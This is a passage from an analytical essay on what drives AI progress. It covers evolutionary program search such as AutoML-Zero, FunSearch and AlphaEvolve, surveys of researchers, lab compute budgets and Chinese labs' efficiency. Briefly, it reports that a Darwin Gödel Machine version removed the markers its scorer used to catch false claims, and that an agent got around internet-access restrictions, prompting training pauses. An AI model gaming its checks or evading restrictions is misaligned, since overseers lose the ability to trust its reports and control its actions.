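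*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to rediscover machine learning through evolutionary search, without a language model. The search, run at Google, started from empty programs and evolved complete learning algorithms. Each program had a Setup part that set the starting values, a Predict part that gave an answer for one example, and a Learn part that adjusted the program's memory using the correct answer. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations that students learn before calculus, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector.

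The search scored each program by its accuracy on small image tasks, such as telling pictures of two kinds of object apart. It repeatedly picked ten programs at random, copied the one with the highest score and usually altered the copy. It might add or remove an instruction, change what an instruction acted on, or rewrite a whole part of the program. It then removed the oldest program from the population.

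Real and colleagues ran their largest experiments on 10,000 processor cores for five days, and they report a speed of 2,000 to 10,000 algorithms a second per core. They do not give the total number of candidates, but these figures imply between 9 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^13 per experiment. This is probably an upper estimate, since the larger tasks must have run more slowly. It also includes duplicates that the software detected and weak candidates that it abandoned early.

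The best evolved algorithm classified 84.1 per cent of the test images correctly. A simple hand-designed neural network scored 82.2 per cent after equally extensive tuning. The evolved algorithm used several techniques that researchers already knew, such as averaging a network's parameters over the course of training. But the search could not have produced convolution, the idea behind LeCun's 1989 network, because the list of instructions had no practical way to express it.

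The designers supplied the three-part structure, the training procedure, the operations and the tasks. They supplied even more in the experiment that gave their most striking result, in which evolution reinvented backpropagation. They allowed only the operations that a small neural network needs, and they fixed the number of instructions in each part. When they scored programs on a single task, the evolved programs had the correct parameters written into them. The designers had to use many tasks, such as 100, for evolution to produce code that could learn the parameters.

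Real and colleagues also varied compute and the search method separately. They compared plain evolution with a version with four improvements: sharing programs between processors, skipping duplicates, using a second set of images, and abandoning weak candidates early.

| Processor cores | Accuracy, plain evolution | Accuracy, improved search | Improved runs that beat a simple neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
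| 10 | 70.0% | 70.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 71.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 70.3% | 73.8% | 53% |

Plain evolution did not beat the neural network at any of these sizes. A hundred times as much compute raised plain evolution's accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 3.3 points for the improved search. Compute drove progress here only after people had found a better way to search.

### Letting a language model make the changes

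Friedberg's experiments in 1958 showed that programs are hard to evolve because a random change usually breaks a program or leaves its score the same. A language model trained on human code can change one line and correct the others that depend on it. It can also suggest techniques from other programs in its training data.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this kind of search to mathematics with FunSearch, which they described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* in December 2023. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented in May 2025, works in much the same way:

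1. A person writes a crude but working program, marks the part to improve, and supplies a second program that scores the results.
2. A database stores the programs found so far with their scores. It divides them into groups, called islands, that evolve mostly separately, so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach.
3. The system picks some of the better programs and shows them to a language model, which it asks for an improvement.
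4. It runs the new program and scores it.
5. It adds working programs to the database, where those with higher scores are more likely to serve as models for later ones.

The language model does not change during the search. It replaces random mutation, and the scorer replaces natural selection.

FunSearch had its best-known success with the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, without any three lying on a line. People wrote a program that adds points one at a time and skips any that break the rule, and FunSearch evolved the short function that decides the order. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

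FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one by one. On one set of test problems, its rules used 0.44 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, while the two standard rules used about 4 per cent more. All ten runs beat both standard rules.

### AlphaEvolve's results

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, but AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in a whole file. AlphaEvolve can also spend hours testing each candidate, and it needs thousands of proposals from the language model instead of the millions FunSearch needed.

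The result that attracted most attention was a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement for such matrices in 56 years. It worked indirectly, starting with a standard program for finding such methods and improving that program through 15 successive changes.

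The 2 per cent saving matters more to mathematicians than to engineers, because multiplying complex numbers takes more work than multiplying ordinary ones. Other researchers soon found a version without complex numbers. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues then tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and improved it on about 20 per cent. Many of the improvements were tiny. For example, it arranged 593 spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Mathematicians had suggested most of the problems on which it made progress and advised on how to state them.

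Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own computing:

| Task | What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in data centres | The rule for choosing a machine | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Training Gemini, Google's language model | How a program splits up matrix multiplications | That program ran 23% faster, and training took 1% less time |
| Running a Transformer | Low-level code for its central calculation | That calculation ran 32% faster |
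| Designing an AI chip | A circuit with some unnecessary bits | Other design tools found the same saving |

These figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check most of them. They are plausible, because each task had an exact measure of success and engineers tested the changes before using them.

### Better proposals or more trials

The clearest evidence of what drives these gains comes from a test in which Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced FunSearch's language model with random mutations. The task was to build the largest possible set of vectors under certain rules, which has 3,003 members. With the language model Codey, two of five runs found the full set within about 2.5 million programs. The random version generated more than 50 million programs but stopped improving at least 240 members short.

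Twenty times as many trials therefore did not make up for worse proposals. The team had even adjusted the random mutations so they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and repeatedly had to add operations by hand. Random mutation still did better than they expected, which they took as evidence that the rest of the system also mattered.

Later systems needed fewer trials. In September 2025 Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, released ShinkaEvolve, which looks for promising programs with as few proposals as possible. One of its tasks was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.634 to about 2.636, and ShinkaEvolve went very slightly higher after trying about 150 programs. AutoML-Zero had tried perhaps 10^13 programs. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison,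 and Lange's team already knew what score was possible, but such a large fall in the number of trials would be hard to explain without better proposals.

It is less clear how good the language model has to be. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch did not benefit from larger models. Codey reached a full solution in two of five runs, and the smaller open model StarCoder in none of five. But if the two models were equally good, two successes in ten runs would still both go to the same model 44 per cent of the time. AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small model, even with the same compute budget. A stronger model probably helps more when it can change a whole program instead of 20 lines.

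The strongest models are not always necessary. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a system using models anyone can download matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. The system had an advantage because those results were already available as targets.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

Evolutionary search seems to work better than simply asking a language model for many programs and keeping the best. Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that showed the model the same starting program every time. It did clearly worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. Removing the background information from the prompt also hurt performance on both, and letting the system change only one part of the program hurt performance on the matrix problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch never reached the full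 set without evolution, or without the surrounding program that people had written.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) challenges these results. It compares evolutionary systems with two simple methods in four areas, including mathematical bounds and machine-learning competitions. The first method uses a model to generate many programs independently and keeps the best. The second gives the model some earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those with higher scores. Both were competitive with the evolutionary systems. In mathematics, changing how people had set up the problem improved the results, whichever search method they used.

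*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) replies that these simple methods did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the areas tested, and did worse in the three areas it examined itself. It recommends its own simple search instead of evolution or repeated sampling.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison on an engineering task: writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity. Every method used the same model, the same scorer and 64 proposals per run. Prompting alone improved little after the first few programs, whereas evolution kept improving, so in this case selection produced gains that further sampling did not.

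Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure success. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, varying both the number of separate runs and the length of each run. The ranking changed with the computing budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was best with forty.

Suppose, for example, that one strategy always scores 70, while another scores 90 on one run in twenty and 50 on the rest. If each gets a single run, the first usually wins. With forty runs, the second has an 87 per cent chance of reaching 90 at least once. The better strategy therefore depends on how much compute a laboratory has.

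Results also vary widely between runs, and *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that this makes apparent improvements expensive to confirm. Many published rankings are based on a few runs at one budget, so they are weak evidence that the more elaborate parts of these systems help. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten records for a total of $28, using one short program without islands or a database. The program still keeps the best solution found so far and tries to improve it, and it started from a competent solver that a person had written.

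There is fairly good evidence that feedback from the scores helps on many problems, though not all. Some newer systems even let the model control the search procedure. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an AI agent decides which earlier ideas to revisit and what to try next, but a separate program still scores every result.

### The need for an automatic scorer

Every system described so far depends on a program that can score the candidates. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which excludes tasks that require manual experiments. It also explains why they chose mathematics and computing, where a program can count multiplications or time a calculation.

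The scorer has to be correct as well as automatic. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices, the scorer rounded every number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximately correct method could not pass as exact. For the data centres, engineers tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. Experts checked the rewritten Transformer code for all possible inputs, because a test on random inputs could have missed a rare error.

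*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw the results. They didn't have to invent the solutions themselves, but they still had to decide exactly what counted as a good one.

Slow scoring can cancel out the computing saved by running fewer trials. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At that rate, testing 5,000 candidates would take one machine 500,000 hours, or 57 years. A laboratory running thousands of machines at once could finish in days, so compute may remain the main limit even when the language model proposes excellent ideas.

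### Searching for better AI

Most of these results are discoveries in mathematics or savings in engineering, and neither makes an AI system more capable by itself. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training comes closer to doing so. Google DeepMind (2025) emphasised that AlphaEvolve had helped to train the language models it runs on.

But the gain was small. At the 2.7-fold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for better methods, a 1 per cent saving in training time equals about four days of progress. Judging by the figures, the program that AlphaEvolve improved had taken up only about 5 per cent of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that, so further trials on the same program could not produce a runaway improvement.

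Other searches have changed how AI systems work or learn. In May 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues released the Darwin Gödel Machine, a programming agent that rewrites its own tools and instructions while its language model stays fixed. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and tests each new one on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It scored lower when the original agent wrote all the changes, or when it kept no archive and always built on the latest version.

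This is a large improvement to an AI system without any further training of its model. But the agent improved at programming, where a program can test the results, and the fixed model presumably limited how far it could go. One version also cheated when Zhang's team asked the agent to stop claiming to have run tools it hadn't run. It removed the markers that the scorer used to catch false claims.

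In October 2025 *Nature* published a learning rule that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had found by computer. They let many agents play 57 Atari games and adjusted a neural network that determined how the agents learned from their results. On these games, the rule beat the best ones people had designed, and it also did well in games not used in the search. It improved further when the team used more varied games.

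This is better evidence than AutoML-Zero that compute can find AI methods that people have not found. The team calculated how to improve the rule instead of trying random changes, so it is not an example of evolution. People also chose what information the rule received and what it could control. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve's approach to a related problem. One search evolves knowledge about individual games, while another evolves a method that must work across all of them.

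Evolutionary search can also adjust a language model's parameters. In September 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues at the company Cognizant randomly changed all the parameters of models as large as 8 billion parameters, scored the altered models, and moved the parameters towards the better versions. With only 30 variants in each round, the method beat standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle.

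Thirty random trials would give a program almost no information about how to build a network of that size from scratch, so the method probably worked because the models already had most of the necessary ability from earlier training. However, in the settings that *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* tested, asking a model for new programs worked better than altering its parameters at random.

### What extra trials can buy

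Once people have set up a problem and its scorer, more compute can lead to discoveries without anyone needing a new idea. If each run of FunSearch has a 4 in 140 chance of finding the 512-point set, about 24 runs give an even chance of success and about 100 give a 95 per cent chance. Compute is a driver here, at least for problems where each run's chance of success is not negligible.

But training the language model used much of the compute before the search began. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that generating two million programs with StarCoder would cost $800 to $1,400 and use about 0.5 per cent of the energy that had gone into training it. That training also needed a huge collection of human-written programs, so Yampolskiy's complaint that nobody had evolved substantial software from scratch, without human help, still holds. However, developers train the model only once and can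 use it for any number of searches.

In AI research, this kind of search can use the prediction error of a newly trained model as its automatic score. Small tests could mislead the search, because some methods, such as the Transformer, save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. A large laboratory could run bigger tests. A thousand trials of 10^22 FLOP each would take 10^25 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the compute for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

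A search of this kind might well find ways to lower prediction error with less computing power. But nobody has the test it would need to find strong AI, one whose scores keep rising with general ability even after thousands of candidates have had the chance to exploit its flaws.

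## What researchers and laboratories report as their main limit, 2022 to 2026

An automated search needs computers to run its trials and people to set up the problem. Estimates of past progress cannot show whether AI developers run short of computers or people first. More direct evidence comes from researchers' reports of what holds up their work and from laboratories' financial accounts, which show what they buy.

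### The Georgetown survey

In the summer of 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University asked AI researchers in the United States how much compute they used and what limited their projects. It reported the results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) explains the method in detail. CSET compiled a list of 27,172 authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences and 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones, from less than 2 per cent of the people listed. About two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities and 29 per cent at companies.

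Respondents first rated what mattered to the success of the project they thought had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 per cent of unique data. These answers describe what a project needs rather than what it lacks. Few people would call their own skill unimportant, even if skilled workers were plentiful.

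Gelles and colleagues asked what respondents would pay for first if the budget for their current project doubled, which comes much closer to the test for a binding constraint. About half would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Only about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

Respondents also reported that, in the previous two years, they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. A shortage of compute had led 76 per cent to revise a project at least sometimes, but 43 per cent had never turned one down for that reason.

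They gave compute much more credit when they looked back over the whole field. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress in the past decade, or would do so in the next:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
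| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

A researcher can believe both that compute drove the field's main advances and that their own project needed another programmer. The forecast is harder to judge because, since 2022, the leading developers have enlarged their training runs about fivefold a year and have also adopted reasoning training. People who credit compute and people who credit algorithms can therefore both cite this period as evidence.

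#### Universities and companies

Gelles and colleagues found that academics reported about as many GPU-hours (one GPU running for an hour) as industry researchers for their most compute-intensive project, despite a common worry that academics are short of compute. The academics had spent much less money, but most used machines that their university already owned, so some may have counted the cost as zero. An hour on an old GPU also counts the same as an hour on a new one, so similar GPU-hours could hide a large gap in computing power.

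Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. They were not significantly more worried that a shortage would stop them from contributing to AI in the next ten years, and most did not consider compute a major reason to leave for industry.

People's answers depended more on how much compute they used than on where they worked. Heavy users worried more about future access to compute and more often made it their first choice for spending extra money. Academics who used a lot of compute were the most worried group.

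#### What the survey missed

Researchers choose projects that fit the machines they have. One respondent, who wanted more compute, wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Researchers who do this never have to reject a project for lack of compute, because they don't plan projects that need more than they have. The survey therefore probably understates how much compute shapes research. Heavy users' answers are also hard to interpret, since they may worry about compute because they chose methods that use a lot of it.

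The survey also came five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and few of its respondents can have worked on models comparable to today's largest. The highest option on the form was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours". By Epoch AI's low estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 GPUs for 90 days, which is 86 million GPU-hours, more than 170 times the 500,000 on the form.

The survey is decent evidence that most American AI researchers in 2022 would have gained more from another colleague than from more GPUs. It provides little evidence about the few laboratories trying to build strong AI.

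### What the laboratories spend

OpenAI told investors in 2024 that it expected to spend $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and total compute spending $6.8 billion.

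Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released, most of it apparently on GPT-4.5. It based the estimate on the number of GPUs, the length of each run and the hourly price of renting a GPU.

| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Final training of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
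| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |

The largest item includes the cost of generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released, so not all of it paid for experiments. The investor documents also use forecasts for the last three months of the year and leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these accounts with estimates of what the companies' models had cost to train. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's spending on research compute and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations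 than of cost, because they leave machines idle more often while people fix failed jobs or decide what to try next.

Most of the laboratories' spending on research compute goes to experiments that compare competing schemes, which is close to what Moravec wanted in 1976. They run these experiments to find better ideas, so a shortage of machines would also slow that search.

Anthropic's spending follows a similar pattern. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the prospectus US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At least $5.93 billion of that, or 66 per cent, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. A year earlier that share was about half.

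Budgets have grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's amended November filing lists total contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Most of that is presumably for compute.

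### Full machines and long queues

People inside the laboratories often describe a shortage of compute. Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that many researchers had long lists of ideas they wanted to try. He guessed that the Gemini programme might go five times faster with ten times the compute. Brockman has described dividing GPUs among OpenAI's teams as painful because so many of the proposals were good.

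But a queue for machines doesn't prove that compute is the main limit. A team that pays nothing for its GPU-hours will ask for more as long as it has anything left to run. Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposed experiments a month and enough machines to run the 50 that look most promising. Ten of those 50 work, and two of the other 50 would have worked, so doubling the machines raises the number of successes from 10 to 12. If the researchers instead understood their models well enough to pick experiments that worked two times in five, they would have 20 successes on the original machines. Better judgement would therefore add five times as many successes as doubling the machines, even though the original machines are full and half the proposals are waiting at either success rate.

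This is compatible with Douglas's own account. He said the difficulty was choosing which ideas to pursue on imperfect evidence, since a change that helps a small model may harm a large one. More compute would provide better evidence, because the laboratory could test each idea on a larger model. But someone would still have to work out why an experiment had failed, which Douglas said was a surprising amount of the work.

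Contracts also encourage full use. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their machines, so running even a mediocre experiment costs it little more than leaving the machines idle. Low use would be equally hard to interpret, because a laboratory that badly needs more compute still has idle machines while an engineer looks for the bug that stopped a job.

The sacrifices companies make to get more compute are better evidence that it limits them than how busy their machines are. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had dropped its video model, Sora, partly to free compute. OpenAI had also set daily limits for some paying users, and Anthropic had begun metering use at peak hours. Anthropic later agreed to pay xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another, which is more than Anthropic spent on compute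 in 2025. The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent during the year.

These sacrifices show that extra compute is worth something to companies, but much of the pressure to make them came from customer demand. When Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", it was explaining that customers wanted more than it could supply. Serving customers uses the same machines as research, so a surge in sales can leave researchers short of compute even if their own work has not changed.

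Part of the shortage was also deliberate. According to Tech Brew, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that losing some customers for a while is better than overestimating demand and going bankrupt. A laboratory that follows this advice will be short of compute when demand is high.

The same companies compete almost as fiercely for researchers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire and offered them enormous pay. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. High pay suggests that good researchers are scarce too, as respondents to the Georgetown survey thought, and that leading laboratories want more of them as well as more machines.

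### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

Trade policy and differences in funding have created a rough natural experiment in how laboratories fare with much less compute than their rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Part of the gap comes from American export controls, which since October 2022 have barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that does arithmetic as fast as its leading H100 but has slower memory and slower links between chips. The American government banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. His opinion that compute was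 the main limit deserves some weight because his laboratory is known for achieving a lot with little compute.

DeepSeek's results nevertheless made many people doubt that compute mattered so much. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much. R1 appeared four months after the first version of o1 and did about as well on several tests.

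Open models in general, whose parameters anyone can download, have lagged by a similar amount. Many of the best come from Chinese companies. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four months.

A four-month lag is shorter than a tenfold gap in compute would produce. Suppose training compute at the leading laboratories grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.7-fold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 13.5-fold a year. A laboratory with the leaders' methods but a tenth of their compute would be log(10) / log(13.5) = 0.88 years behind, or almost 11 months. A four-month lag corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only about 2.4-fold, so something has made up the other factor of four.

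The factor might be smaller than that, because the tenfold gap is in total spending, and a company with a small budget can put a larger share of it into one large training run. Chinese companies may also have more compute than their accounts suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference could be smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent machines abroad.

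#### More efficient methods

Researchers with limited computing power have a reason to look for methods that use less of it. DeepSeek found a way to compress the record that a Transformer keeps of earlier text. It also developed a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question instead of training a second network to judge them. A laboratory planning a huge training run may be more reluctant to risk it on an untested method.

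This explains how DeepSeek could do more with its machines, but not why it would stay close to companies that can read its papers. If both sides adopt the same method, the side with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI doubts that poorer laboratories improve their methods faster, because larger ones can run more experiments, and because modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Some methods also save more compute at larger scales, which would widen the gap.

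#### Copying ideas

Teams that are behind often have some idea of how the leader got its results. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1.

Followers evidently still have to do many experiments of their own. If copying saved them most of the cost of research, they should use a larger share of their compute for final training runs than OpenAI does. Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's appears larger, but most of the difference comes from one video model whose cost is very uncertain, and without that model MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent.

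#### Learning from stronger models

Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this with its model Claude. It claims that MiniMax alone extracted over 13 million exchanges, which Epoch AI thinks could amount to 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of its R1 model's ability to smaller models made by Alibaba.

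The scores of those smaller models show how much they can learn this way. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA Diamond tests science:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
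| Trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI considers this the most convincing explanation and guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. This is roughly consistent with the missing factor of four.

If DeepSeek progressed by learning from a leader's stronger model, its short lag behind that leader is poor evidence that compute is unimportant. DeepSeek would have needed less compute because the leader had already used it, and its next model would depend on the leader's next model. If every laboratory had DeepSeek's budget, they might all progress much more slowly than DeepSeek did, because none would have a stronger model to learn from.

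#### Tests that hide the gap

The table also shows that a benchmark can easily make a weaker model look nearly equal to a stronger one. The model with 7 billion parameters is less than five points behind R1 on MATH but more than 22 points behind on the science questions. Small models trained on a larger one's answers often do well on reasoning tests but recall fewer facts.

The measured lag of open models depends on the subject. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with about four months overall. So the tests probably explain some of the missing factor of four, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because people pay to use these models for real work.

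#### Rivals with similar machines

Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete for the lead, and that greater efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The evidence from China supports this fairly well, although companies with more money can hire more researchers as well as buy more chips.

Smaller differences in compute matter less, and the ranking of companies that can all afford enormous machines seems to depend largely on people and methods. Anthropic's bill for cloud computing was only a little over 40 per cent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet the two companies led in programming agents by early 2026. At the end of 2025, Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, more than the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI rented, but it was still trying to catch up. Meta may have been using about half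 of its chips to select advertisements and posts, which would have left its AI laboratory with roughly as much compute as Anthropic, though probably less than OpenAI.

### Chips, buildings and power

A laboratory with the money for more compute may still have to wait for it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long each kind of expansion takes:

| What the laboratory needs | Approximate cost | Wait |
|---|---|---|
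| To rent GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| To buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Builders can sometimes move much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

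The slowdown that Epoch AI expected from these delays had not appeared in spending by late 2026. OpenAI's compute, measured by cost, was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast, but the company planned to triple its budget in 2026, and Anthropic's was growing fourfold. Both companies could expand faster than chip production because they had started with a small share of the world's supply. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute in operation, and the five largest developers together probably used less than half.

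Laboratories cannot indefinitely increase their compute faster than the world total grows. Suppose that two laboratories together have 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share would grow by a third a year, so it would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 per cent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

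Delays already keep many AI chips out of use. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. The other 20% to 40% had yet to be installed or switched on.

Long waits also mean that underestimating demand leads to shortages. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so what it had in early 2026 depended on its forecasts from late 2024 or early 2025. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times higher than a year earlier, and it would have been reckless to buy capacity on the assumption of that much growth.

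By October, Anthropic was struggling to get enough cloud capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly regarded it as a competitor, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Its prospectus warns investors about shortages of chips and equipment, and about permits, lawsuits and supply problems that delay power grid connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

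Money could also become the limit. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of new data centres, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of loans connected with the project. Many were arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so lenders were willing to rely on future growth. They may be less willing if the amounts keep multiplying.

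These delays show that the laboratories want more compute than they can get, but not how much faster AI would improve if they had it, especially since they would use some of it to serve paying customers.

### Training paused for safety

In 2026 some training stopped for a different reason. OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

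The companies had the machines and knew how to continue these training runs, but they did not trust their methods for keeping the models under control. More GPUs would not have restarted the runs sooner. The companies lacked an idea for controlling the models, which is a different kind of idea from those that make a model more capable.

The August pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of the companies' work, so they are weak evidence of what normally limits AI research. Anthropic does not intend to slow down for long on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as committing the company to admit outside evaluators but leaving any general slowdown until the whole industry agrees to it.

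## Whether AI researchers would still be limited by compute, 2023 to 2026

Leading laboratories compete for researchers as well as chips, but AI models may soon be able to do researchers' work. A laboratory could then run thousands of copies of such a model, and its research might be limited by compute for experiments rather than by labour.

In 1998 Moravec doubted that ten researchers with enormous computers could make the discoveries AI needed. Automating AI research raises the opposite question of how much faster an enormous number of researchers would make discoveries on existing computers. Whether a *software intelligence explosion* is possible depends largely on the answer. In this scenario, AI systems find better methods, which make the next systems more capable and let them run on less computing power, and those systems find further methods even sooner, without new chips.

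### How easily labour replaces compute

Researchers can save compute by designing better experiments, choosing among them more carefully and stopping the failures early. They cannot save it where only a large run will show whether an idea works. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the constant-elasticity production function:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

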